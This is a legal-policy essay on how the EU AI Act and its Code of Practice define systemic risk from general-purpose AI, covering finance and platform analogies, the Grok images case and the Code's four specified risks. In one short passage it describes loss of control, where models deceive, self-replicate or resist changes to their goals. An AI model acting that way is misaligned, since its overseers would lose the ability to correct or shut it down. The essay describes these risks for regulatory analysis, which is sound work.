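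The figures Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, work out to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP on the usual formula. That is far below the 10^23 threshold, though they count this version as above it. The freely available version therefore probably fails both parts of the Commission's test. It could still count as general, because the test is only indicative and the Commission allows for exceptions.

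Annex XIII suggests that the legislators did not mean the definition to be closed. It lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission must consider when it designates a model. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. They may be right, but the legislators could have included the entry simply to cover language models that also read DNA.

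They propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). It could revise the Guidelines to drop the language requirement or accept generality within a specialised field. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that a dangerous model no longer has to be general-purpose. Or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though these do not currently list biological AI models.

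Qureshi and colleagues favour combining designation with new Guidelines, which the Commission could do without the legislators. Designation alone looks fragile, because the Commission would have to argue that ESM3 is general-purpose despite its own published test. It would then have to argue that ESM3's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models, which are far better at almost everything except proteins. An amendment would take years, but it would rightly focus on what the model could help someone do.

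## Is this what "systemic risk" means in finance and platform law?

Bank regulators had used the term "systemic risk" for decades before the AI Act, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already imposed duties under the same name. The three uses have less in common than the shared name suggests. A bank regulator reading Article 3(65) of the AI Act would recognise the concern with how harm spreads, but would probably be surprised that the definition starts from the capabilities of a single product.

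### A chain of failing banks

In a much-cited 2003 definition, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describe systemic risk as the chance that a whole system, not just one part, will fail. In the fuller version that Carey quotes, the sign of this risk is that most or all of the parts move together. After the 2008 financial crisis, Steven Schwarcz refined the idea by emphasising how one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

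An example with invented figures shows how such a chain works. A bank's capital absorbs its losses, and the bank fails when its losses exceed its capital.

- Bank A has €10 million of capital and loses €15 million on property loans, so it fails.
- Bank B has €8 million of capital and had lent A €12 million. It recovers nothing and fails.
- Bank C has €6 million of capital and had lent B €9 million. It fails as well.
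- Bank D has €5 million of capital and had lent C only €3 million. It survives, and the cascade stops.

B and C never made a bad property loan. A supervisor who examined only C's ordinary customers would have judged the bank sound, because the danger came from lending between the banks. If the lenders had recovered half their money, B would have lost €6 million and survived, and only A would have failed. Banks can also fail together without lending to each other, if they hold the same kind of property loans when prices fall.

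After the 2008 crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) of its founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The article, quoted in a 2025 draft paper by Hacker and colleagues, adds that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree", so a firm doesn't have to be large or sophisticated to matter. The reference to the internal market also makes the AI Act's requirement of a "significant impact on the Union market" seem less odd. Hacker and colleagues consider that requirement better suited to the concept's financial origins.

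The legislators did not necessarily misuse a banking term. A 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined risks to the systems that society depends on, such as health, transport and telecommunications. It covered infectious disease and terrorism, and expressly left financial markets aside. The AI Act's concern with biological weapons fits that tradition fairly well, because a pandemic can overwhelm hospitals across a continent even if it began with one person using one model.

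### Harm on very large platforms

The DSA's systemic-risk duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, or roughly a tenth of the population. The law doesn't define systemic risk. Article 34 instead requires these companies to assess four categories of it:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination;
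- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

One illegal post is not a systemic risk. The DSA's recitals refer to rapid and wide spread, and Article 34 requires companies to consider how their recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, contribute to it. In a current case, the European Commission objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). That objection concerns how the service presents videos, and it could hold even if every video were lawful.

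| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A possible threat to the financial system, from any type of firm or market | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, or designation by the Commission |
| Who looks for the risk | Public authorities, alongside the firms | The platform | The model's provider |
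| Where the risk arises | In links between firms and in assets they all hold | In the design and use of the service | In the capabilities of a model |
| How harm spreads | From firm to firm | From user to user | From the model into the products built on it |

Hacker and colleagues think that the DSA handles systemic risk better than the AI Act. A platform keeps its DSA duties as long as it has enough users, even if its technology is dated, so the DSA largely avoids the AI Act's problem of models dropping out of the systemic-risk class when rivals overtake them. The DSA also has no market test. A user count is a crude measure, but it works for platforms because their harms mostly grow with their audience. With a model that can help make a biological weapon, a single malicious user could cause the harm.

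The most important difference is probably who looks for the risk. No bank can see the whole network of loans, so public authorities monitor the system and can require banks to hold extra capital. The DSA and the AI Act require the company whose product creates the risk to assess it first, and the Commission checks that assessment afterwards.

Carey and Hacker and colleagues also differ somewhat on where financial crises begin. Carey says systemic risk in finance comes from failures inside the system, whereas much of the risk from AI comes from the way models interact with the society around them. Hacker and colleagues say the initial shock to a bank can also come from outside, for example from a war or a drought. The two accounts are compatible if the shock is separated from its spread, because the links between banks turn a banking crisis into a systemic one whatever started it.

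### What a test of one model can miss

For Hacker and colleagues, decades of research on systemic risk concern interaction between components, so a definition built on the capabilities of one component starts in the wrong place. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems they derive four criteria for a systemic risk from AI or platforms: 

1. The harm is large in scale and scope.
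2. It is collective, meaning that it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals.
3. It may be irreversible.
4. It arises in a complex, interconnected system, where effects can cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They apply these to false statements by chatbots. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. The harm to him was serious, but they consider such a case exceptional rather than systemic. The risk becomes systemic when plausible falsehoods are so common that people stop trusting sources of information in general, including evidence in court. That loss of trust affects even people whom no chatbot has ever mentioned, and correcting individual errors would not easily reverse it.

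The criteria have no thresholds, so two careful assessors could still disagree about whether a harm is collective enough. They also overlap with the current regime more than the criticism implies, since the Code of Practice already lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk.

The four levels at which Hacker and colleagues locate the risks are more of a challenge to Article 55, because it fits them unevenly.

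When hundreds of products depend on a single model, a flaw in the model appears in all of them. For example, a biased model can introduce the same bias into recruitment, lending and moderation software. The AI Act's phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain" describes this level of systemic risk well.

**Several models.** Firms use different models that resemble one another because their makers used similar data or designs. In a market panic, the models may all recommend selling at once. Suppose that twenty investment funds each sell €500 million of the same bonds within an hour. One such sale might barely move the price, but €10 billion of sales could cause a crash, and the falling price might lead the models to recommend selling more. Each provider could test its own model and find the advice sensible. Banks that hold the same property loans create a similar risk.

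A model can operate **within a platform**, either producing content that the platform distributes or deciding what the platform distributes. Hacker and colleagues call the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced on X a nearly perfect example. Another example is a recommender that steers people into echo chambers by maximising engagement.

A police force uses software to decide where to patrol. If past records reflect biased policing, the software sends more officers to the same districts, where they record more offences, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. Even a quite simple model can cause this damage, because an institution with authority acts on it and the institution's decisions produce the next round of data.

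Article 55 partly covers the last three levels, because the duty to assess includes risks from a model's use as well as its development. But the Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Herding among investment models doesn't require such capabilities, and patrol software is probably not general-purpose. Other rules may apply to those cases, including financial supervision and the Act's own rules on high-risk systems. The criticism is stronger for risks that arise from several providers' models together, because each provider can comply in full while nobody examines the combined risk.

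### Who fills in the blanks?

Carey makes a different complaint, that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, meaning that it makes doubt about what AI will do a normal, lasting part of the law, when one would expect the law to reduce it. Carey finds this both in the science the rules depend on and in the rules themselves.

Regulation based on risk needs experts who can say where the danger begins, and the science of general-purpose models may not yet allow that. Legislators can also go wrong when scientists are confident. Carey retells the story of an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, designed to let small fish escape so that stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish, because those are the most likely to produce large offspring. Regulators and courts applying Article 55 will have to choose their experts while researchers still disagree, and their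 choice will shape what counts as a systemic risk.

The rules face a dilemma that Carey takes from Julia Black, a scholar of regulation. Detailed rules give companies certainty but make it hard for regulators to adapt when something unforeseen appears, while loose rules let regulators adapt but leave companies unsure what will be expected of them. Carey thinks the AI Act leaves companies with a good deal of this uncertainty because its central term has no clear boundary.

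In practice, the companies do much of the work of drawing that boundary. They have the technical knowledge, took part in the consultations on the Code, and carry out the assessments. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure and model, and points to the lower place of fundamental rights in the Code's drafts. This preference isn't necessarily cynical, since it is easier to test whether a model can write malware than whether it weakens democratic debate.

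Vague wording also benefits the regulator. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Palumbo, who worries that the systemic-risk rules delegate political discretion with a weak democratic basis. Financial supervisors, by comparison, have fairly explicit mandates and indicators. Hacker and colleagues also cite the critic Griffin, who argues that turning such broad concepts into concrete measures always involves value choices and power struggles among regulators, companies, civil society and experts.

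Those struggles are already visible in platform law. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA. A regulator under such pressure can quietly narrow a vague term case by case, but to delete a specific duty it would have to go back to the legislators and argue for the change publicly.

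### The case for a loose term and a narrow duty

The argument for leaving the duties in Article 55 open also applies to the term "systemic risk". Legislators struggled to fit ChatGPT into the original proposal for the AI Act, which Carey cites as evidence that rigid categories slow lawmakers down. If the Act had a closed list of systemic risks, the Parliament and the Council might have to negotiate again whenever a new danger appeared.

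That flexibility creates legal uncertainty for companies. Still, a company that knows its own model better than anyone else does has some ability to assess what the model could do, even when the question is open.

As for interaction, a duty on a single company has to concern things the company can control. A provider can test its model, train it to refuse certain requests, restrict access and monitor use, but it can't inspect a rival's model or order an investment fund to buy advice elsewhere. If the Commission fined one provider for the bond crash described above, it would be punishing that company largely for other people's decisions. Article 55's focus on the individual model follows naturally from the choice to regulate individual providers.

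This reply seems right about Article 55, but it leaves no one responsible for the bond crash. Finance deals with the same problem by giving public authorities a view of the whole system. The AI Act has no close equivalent. The scientific panel comes nearest, but its alerts to the Commission concern particular models. The problem is therefore better described as a gap in public supervision than as a defect in the duty on providers.

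Carey identifies a related gap between the duties on models and those on the systems built on them. A provider must assess the systemic risks of its model, while a firm that puts the model into a product may have little more than transparency duties unless the product counts as high-risk. Yet the product usually causes the harm. Carey concedes that extending the duties to these firms could overburden small companies and divide responsibility among too many parties.

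The argument from control is much weaker where one corporate group owns both the model and the service that spreads its output, as with Grok and X.

### Recital 118 and the Grok images

Large platforms increasingly have AI models built into them, so the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) can overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act gives priority to the DSA in these cases. If a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine, the presumption is that the company has met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless somebody identifies a significant systemic risk in the model that falls outside the DSA.

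The presumption sensibly spares a company from assessing the same risk twice, but it appears only in a recital, which cannot by itself cancel a duty in an article. It also depends on the quality of the platform's assessment. A search engine's report on misinformation is unlikely to show whether the model behind the search engine could help someone grow a pathogen. That risk would fall under the exception only once somebody had identified it, and a provider that relies on the presumption has less reason to look for it.

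Hacker and colleagues argue that the recital can work only if companies assess the two kinds of risk together. A platform would have to examine how AI changes each of its existing risks, and a model's provider would have to study the model in the setting where people use it. Both would have to look for dangers that arise only from the combination. For Microsoft's Bing, this means studying how often the chatbot's model makes errors and how those errors affect what people find and believe when they search.

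The events on X show how badly the arrangement can fail. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. Users then began asking the chatbot to undress real people in photographs, including children. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which 23,000 appeared to show children.

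Before Grok, image software could already undress people in photographs. But Grok let anyone on X make such a picture with a short written request, and the picture could spread there at once. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated it a very large platform in 2023.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the DSA on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and mitigated the risks of Grok and sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding functions with a critical impact on the platform (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. By then, X had restricted image editing to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. A Commission official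 told reporters that these steps did not remove the wider concerns.

Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports X had produced under the DSA. None assessed Grok, although it was either part of X's service or a related system and so, in Vergnolle's view, belonged in them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On a generous reading of Recital 118, such a report could have supported a presumption that the AI Act's duties for the model were fulfilled, even though the platform had never examined the model. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision on Grok. The €120 million fine it imposed on X in December 2025 was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks.

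### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, from November 2025, would have given the DSA a larger role. Hacker and colleagues interpret one of its recitals to mean that only the Commission's DSA team would have conducted advance investigations of these combined services.

The final law gives the AI Office exclusive competence under the AI Act over AI systems integrated into very large platforms and search engines, and over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This has applied since 2 August 2026. It mainly moves work from national authorities to Brussels, because the AI Office already supervised the models themselves. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions. One concerns financial institutions, so some of the AI that banks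 use stays with supervisors who are used to thinking about contagion.

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. The Council and the Parliament each proposed it during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

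The DSA remains in use alongside it. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously.

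If the events of January 2026 happened again, the ban could apply to Grok whatever its capabilities, without proof of a systemic risk. X would still have to account for its risk assessment under the DSA. Article 55 would probably add the least, because less advanced image models can also undress people in photographs. A provider could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, however many people it harms.

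## Which risks must a provider assess?

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not name any. Under Article 56, codes of practice should help to identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks from their models, though each decides for itself whether it has found any.

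The drafters started with six named risks, then merged two and removed large-scale discrimination. Much of the criticism of the list stems from that decision.

### How six risks became four

The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The drafters also held workshops for providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. ALLAI, a Dutch civil-society group, reports in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that its expert, Catelijne Muller, presented its views on the safety chapter several times.

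The first draft, of 14 November 2024, listed cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. As Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises it, manipulation was a broad category that included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The discrimination had to be illegal, according to *EU AI Act in Action*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump. The list was open-ended, and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* mentions public health as another possible area.

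A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". The drafters kept discrimination but limited it to harm arising from a model's own tendencies, which excluded deliberate use of a model to discriminate. They said they chose the risks by considering the legal definition, whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed.

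In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". They explained in their notes in the third draft that they had focused the main list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the risks they had left out serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
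|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| CBRN | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named | For potential consideration | Left to the provider's own search |

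The drafters' notes mostly credit "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, so it is hard to trace each change to a particular group. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise. They describe considerable tension during the negotiations between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society and those who wanted equal attention to harms such as rights violations, which may be more likely to happen now but make a provider's costs harder to predict.

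The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Under the third draft, a signatory had to add another risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose one. The final text requires signatories to look for other risks for every model, and adds public mental health and concentration of power to the examples. It also adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk.

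At the same time, the final Code spells out more grounds for dropping a risk. The third draft's list of characteristics referred only to large-scale negative effects. The final list requires a significant impact on the Union market and the potential to spread through the value chain. Both conditions were already in Article 3(65), so the law did not change, but a company following the Code now applies them as separate tests.

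### The open search

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out the search in three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic.
2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from its model.

A signatory starts its list of risks from five types, which concern health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society in general. The Code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment, damage to democratic processes and sexual images made without consent. A signatory must also consider research and general trends, what it knows about its own and similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. A signatory that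 ignored a published warning from the panel would therefore have trouble defending its list.

To analyse the nature of a risk, the signatory looks at two sets of characteristics. The Code calls three of these characteristics essential: specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread through the value chain. They repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). The word "essential" strongly suggests that a risk must have all three, though Samwald and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

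The six contributing characteristics are that the risk

- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with its reach;
- can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- can set off other risks or a chain reaction;
- is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not score these or require a minimum number of them. They can strengthen the case for a risk only if it already meets all the essential conditions.

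The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances" and other factors as sources of risk. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts or favouring one group of people over another. Affordances concern the conditions in which the model operates, including its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. None of these is a systemic risk by itself. For example, the ability to plan over a long period may be useful for organising a conference but dangerous if the model can also control a power station.

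Recital (g) of the Code affects how providers identify all systemic risks. It refers to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to ignore a possible serious harm. A current lack of data is therefore a poor reason to leave out a risk. Signatories also accept that, when they identify risks, they should consider where current trends in adoption and development are leading.

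### The four specified risks

A signatory must assess the four specified risks whatever it finds in its search for risks. It cannot skip one on the grounds that the model seems harmless in that respect, although it may investigate a remote risk in less depth than a pressing one.

- **CBRN** covers attacks and accidents. The concern is that a model could make it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or could significantly increase the harm they can do. It therefore includes help for an expert as well as for a novice, at any stage from design to release.
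- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists possible causes such as goals that differ from human intentions, deception, self-replication and the ability to create or improve AI models without human involvement.
- **Cyber offence** concerns large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might find unknown flaws in software, write the code to exploit them, or let a small group attack many targets at once.
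- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code pays particular attention to long conversations, messages tailored to one person and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

The word "significantly" appears in the descriptions of CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. That fits the reading of Article 3(65) under which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it markedly worse. The description of loss of control makes no comparison with the risk without AI, which makes sense because, unlike the other three risks, it would not exist without AI.

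Appendix 1 of the Code lists risks, characteristics and sources, but short descriptions leave borderline cases. Under Recital (i), signatories should resolve doubts by reading the appendix in good faith in light of Article 3(2) of the Act, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. A provider therefore cannot exclude a disabling attack on thousands of hospitals because the Code's example refers to "critical infrastructure" and a particular hospital is not on some official list. The probability of serious harm from a chatbot's correct answer to a school chemistry question is tiny, so the AI Office should not treat that answer as a CBRN risk.

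Good faith does not help much when the definition is unclear. If two lawyers disagree about what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means, a rule that refers them back to Article 3(65) will not settle the disagreement, because the phrase comes from that article.

### An example: dependence on AI companions

Some people use chatbots as friends or partners, and a few may come to depend on them so heavily that they withdraw from other people. The Code does not name this risk, but it does name public mental health, so a provider's open search for risks should cover it.

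In an invented example, a provider's leading model powers its own chatbot, which has 40 million users in the EU. The provider's monitoring suggests that 0.25% of users, or 100,000 people, show signs of serious dependence, up from 0.2%, or 80,000 people, with its previous model.

A provider would find it difficult to leave dependence off the initial list. Signatories accept that they should consider the software into which others may foreseeably build a model, and a companion app is an obvious case. This weakens the argument that the problem comes from the product rather than the model, for example from the chatbot's invented personality or from notifications that urge users to return.

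The risk has some of the contributing characteristics but not others. It clearly grows with reach, and it may grow with capability if better memory and a more natural voice make the chatbot harder to leave. It could be difficult to reverse for some users. It does not allow a few people to cause enormous harm, and it probably develops over months.

A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider's easiest argument for excluding this risk is that it isn't. People became attached to much simpler chatbots, so the type of harm is not new. The provider would have to decide whether an increase from 0.2% to 0.25% is significant. A company could describe that increase as twenty thousand more people or as one-twentieth of a percentage point, and the Code gives no figure for what counts as significant.

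A provider could also drop the risk by arguing that it has no significant impact on the Union market. That argument is weaker, because depression and isolation lead to medical costs and lost working time. But someone would have to estimate those costs, and a provider that wants to drop the risk has little reason to commission the study.

Whether the harm can spread through the value chain depends on who uses the model. If dozens of firms build companions on it, all of their products could show the same tendency to encourage attachment. If only the provider's own chatbot has the problem, the provider could call it a defect in one product. That argument is risky if the provider also sells the model to other developers, because the definition covers harm that could spread later.

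Harmful manipulation might cover part of the problem even if the provider drops dependence from its open search. A chatbot that exploits lonely users' trust to change their political views fits the description well if it does so on a large scale. Dependence that nobody planned fits less well, because the final text refers to "strategic" distortion. The third draft had proposed a test for manipulative techniques that applied whatever the AI system's maker or operator intended. Without that wording, a provider has to rely on the good-faith rule. Under that rule, serious harm to 100,000 people should outweigh the fact that nobody planned it.

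### Are fundamental rights optional?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, criticized the March 2025 change within days. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions bias and threats to privacy. CDT also argues that a model among the most advanced is already likely to have large effects, so asking whether each risk comes from its most advanced abilities adds a second requirement.

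That argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". A voluntary code cannot remove that condition. A model can be classified as posing systemic risk without every risk from it being systemic.

CDT makes a stronger argument when it compares the list with the rest of the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be odd if a company had to report such a breach but could decide in advance that the risk was not worth assessing. The two duties do not have to match exactly, since a company can report an accident that it had no duty to predict. Still, the reporting duty makes it hard to argue that the legislators saw fundamental rights as outside providers' responsibilities.

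CDT also argues that discrimination passes the drafters' own test. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that holds for current models, greater capability makes at least one form of bias worse. The finding covers one dialect in one country, and the wider evidence on model size and bias is mixed, so it is a reason to assess the risk but doesn't prove that the risk is systemic.

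A provider cannot rule out discriminatory bias as a source of systemic risk just because the Code lists it among a model's propensities and Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to capabilities. The same reasoning would exclude loss of control, which is one of the four specified risks and also depends largely on propensities, such as resistance to changes in the model's goals.

### Do other laws fill the gap?

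The drafters' second reason for removing discrimination was that other laws deal with it better. CDT finds gaps in each of those laws.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover some uses of a model, such as recruitment, but a general chatbot may fall outside them. Where the rules apply, Article 9 requires the firm to manage only those risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. If the bias is in the underlying model, a recruitment firm may be able to do little about it. The third draft also required model providers to share only limited information with such firms, and CDT notes that this information did not include measures for detecting bias in the training data.

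The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply to models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. The Digital Services Act requires fundamental rights assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital "gatekeepers", requires no such assessment.

This is good evidence of a gap in other laws, and the gap has grown since CDT wrote. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so some of the protection that the drafters relied on does not yet apply. But we can't infer what Article 55 means from that gap, because the legislators may have left some harms without a suitable rule.

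The final Code addresses part of the criticism. Every signatory must now consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code lists discrimination as an example. Calling these risks optional is slightly unfair, because signatories must look for them, even though they may identify none. Hacker and colleagues say the mention of discrimination supports their view that it can be a systemic risk. But they doubt that providers or the AI Office will give it much attention in practice, because the Code focuses so clearly on the four specified risks.

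In the third draft, a provider had to define levels of risk in advance, including one it considered unacceptable, for the named risks but not for any others. CDT adds that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified, so they did not have to check whether it had missed any.

### The case for a short list, and the case against any list

A list of four risks makes compliance easier to check. If every signatory has to assess cyber offence, the AI Office can compare the assessments and see which are thin. If companies could choose which risks to assess, each might pick different ones and describe them in different terms, and the AI Office would spend much of its time arguing about which risks they should have included. A much longer list might make the assessments shallow, because few companies could evaluate thirty risks thoroughly.

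The drafters' stated reason for removing discrimination from the list was specificity, and the list has to be judged on that reason. Ease of checking does not explain the removal. Under the second draft, a risk already had to be one that a provider could meaningfully assess, and discrimination qualified. Researchers have measured bias in language models for years. Harmful manipulation, which stayed on the list, is arguably harder to measure because it depends on how people respond.

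In a statement published with the final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called specificity the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They urged the Commission to state publicly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. The short list of severe risks and the small group of companies come from the same reading of Article 3(65). Anyone who wants a longer list therefore has to accept a larger group of companies as well, or explain why the reading is right for companies but wrong for risks.

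Some in industry think that even the present Code asks too much. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He was objecting to the whole Code, but applied to the list, the argument would be that Article 55 covers only risks that meet the Act's definition, while the Code makes signatories assess four risks without first asking whether a particular model poses them. The open search also makes them consider subjects remote from most models, such as animal welfare.

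Article 56 expressly allows a code of practice to identify types of systemic risk, and providers don't have to sign one. Finding that a risk is negligible is also a normal result of an assessment. A provider that wants to show that its model cannot help to build a weapon will have to investigate this anyway.

A stronger form of the company's complaint is that the list appears in the Code rather than in official guidelines. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office observed that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign, and that the list might therefore belong in guidelines, but it stayed in the Code. A company outside the Code has no formal duty to assess the four risks by name and must work from the definition alone, though it would probably struggle to convince the Commission that it had not thought of cyber offence.

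A signatory that assesses only the four risks could still breach Article 55 if its model clearly creates another.

### What a longer list looks like

While the Code was still in its first draft, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) tried to draw up a wider list in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Their search for academic writing on large-scale harm from AI produced 1,781 documents. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and they selected 86 documents.

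From these they derived 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

Most of them have a place in the Code. Control, security and warfare overlap heavily with the specified risks of loss of control, cyber offence and CBRN, and harmful manipulation covers parts of democracy and information. Discrimination, the environment, economic security, the welfare of non-humans and the concentration of power appear among the examples for the open search. In the Code, irreversible change is a characteristic of risks rather than a separate risk. Governance, meaning the failure of institutions to keep up with AI, is the exception, because a provider could do little about it by testing a model.

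The taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that the drafters overlooked something. It is better evidence that they ranked the risks differently from the academic literature, though even that inference needs care. Uuk and colleagues describe what scholars have discussed and do not judge whether the risks are plausible. Their search covered only works in English and included research on AI in general. They adopted the Act's definition of systemic risk but in practice applied it to large threats to whole societies or economies, so they did not filter out risks that older models create just as easily. Their first version also relied on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, with more thorough coding to follow.

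They also conclude that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, which is awkward for any list of this kind. Three of the Code's specified risks are easy to describe in terms of a culprit or a sudden event, such as an attack, a break-in or a loss of control over a model. A slow loss of trust in institutions is harder to attribute to a model, let alone to a particular release.

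### Has anyone found a fifth risk?

The open search matters only if it sometimes leads companies to add a risk, and it is unclear whether any signatory has done so. The best evidence would be in the Model Reports, which signatories send to the AI Office and which describe each model's risks and safeguards. Outsiders may see much less. The third draft required companies to publish such documents only where this was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and CDT objected that secrecy had become the default.

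Under the Code, a signatory that identifies a systemic risk must write scenarios of how the risk could materialise, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. If a provider does all of this for discrimination or for dependence on chatbots, the open search is working. A chapter on bias in a company's public documents would not be enough to show that it had identified a fifth risk, because companies test for bias for many reasons, including their reputation and their customers' demands.

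A report that lists only the four specified risks is harder to interpret. The provider may have searched honestly and found no other risk specific to its model's most advanced capabilities, a result the Code allows. Or it may have stopped looking once it had a reason to drop each candidate. The AI Office can tell which happened only if the provider records the risks it rejected and why, so those records deserve at least as much attention as the final list.

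## How is a systemic risk assessed, and how good are the methods?

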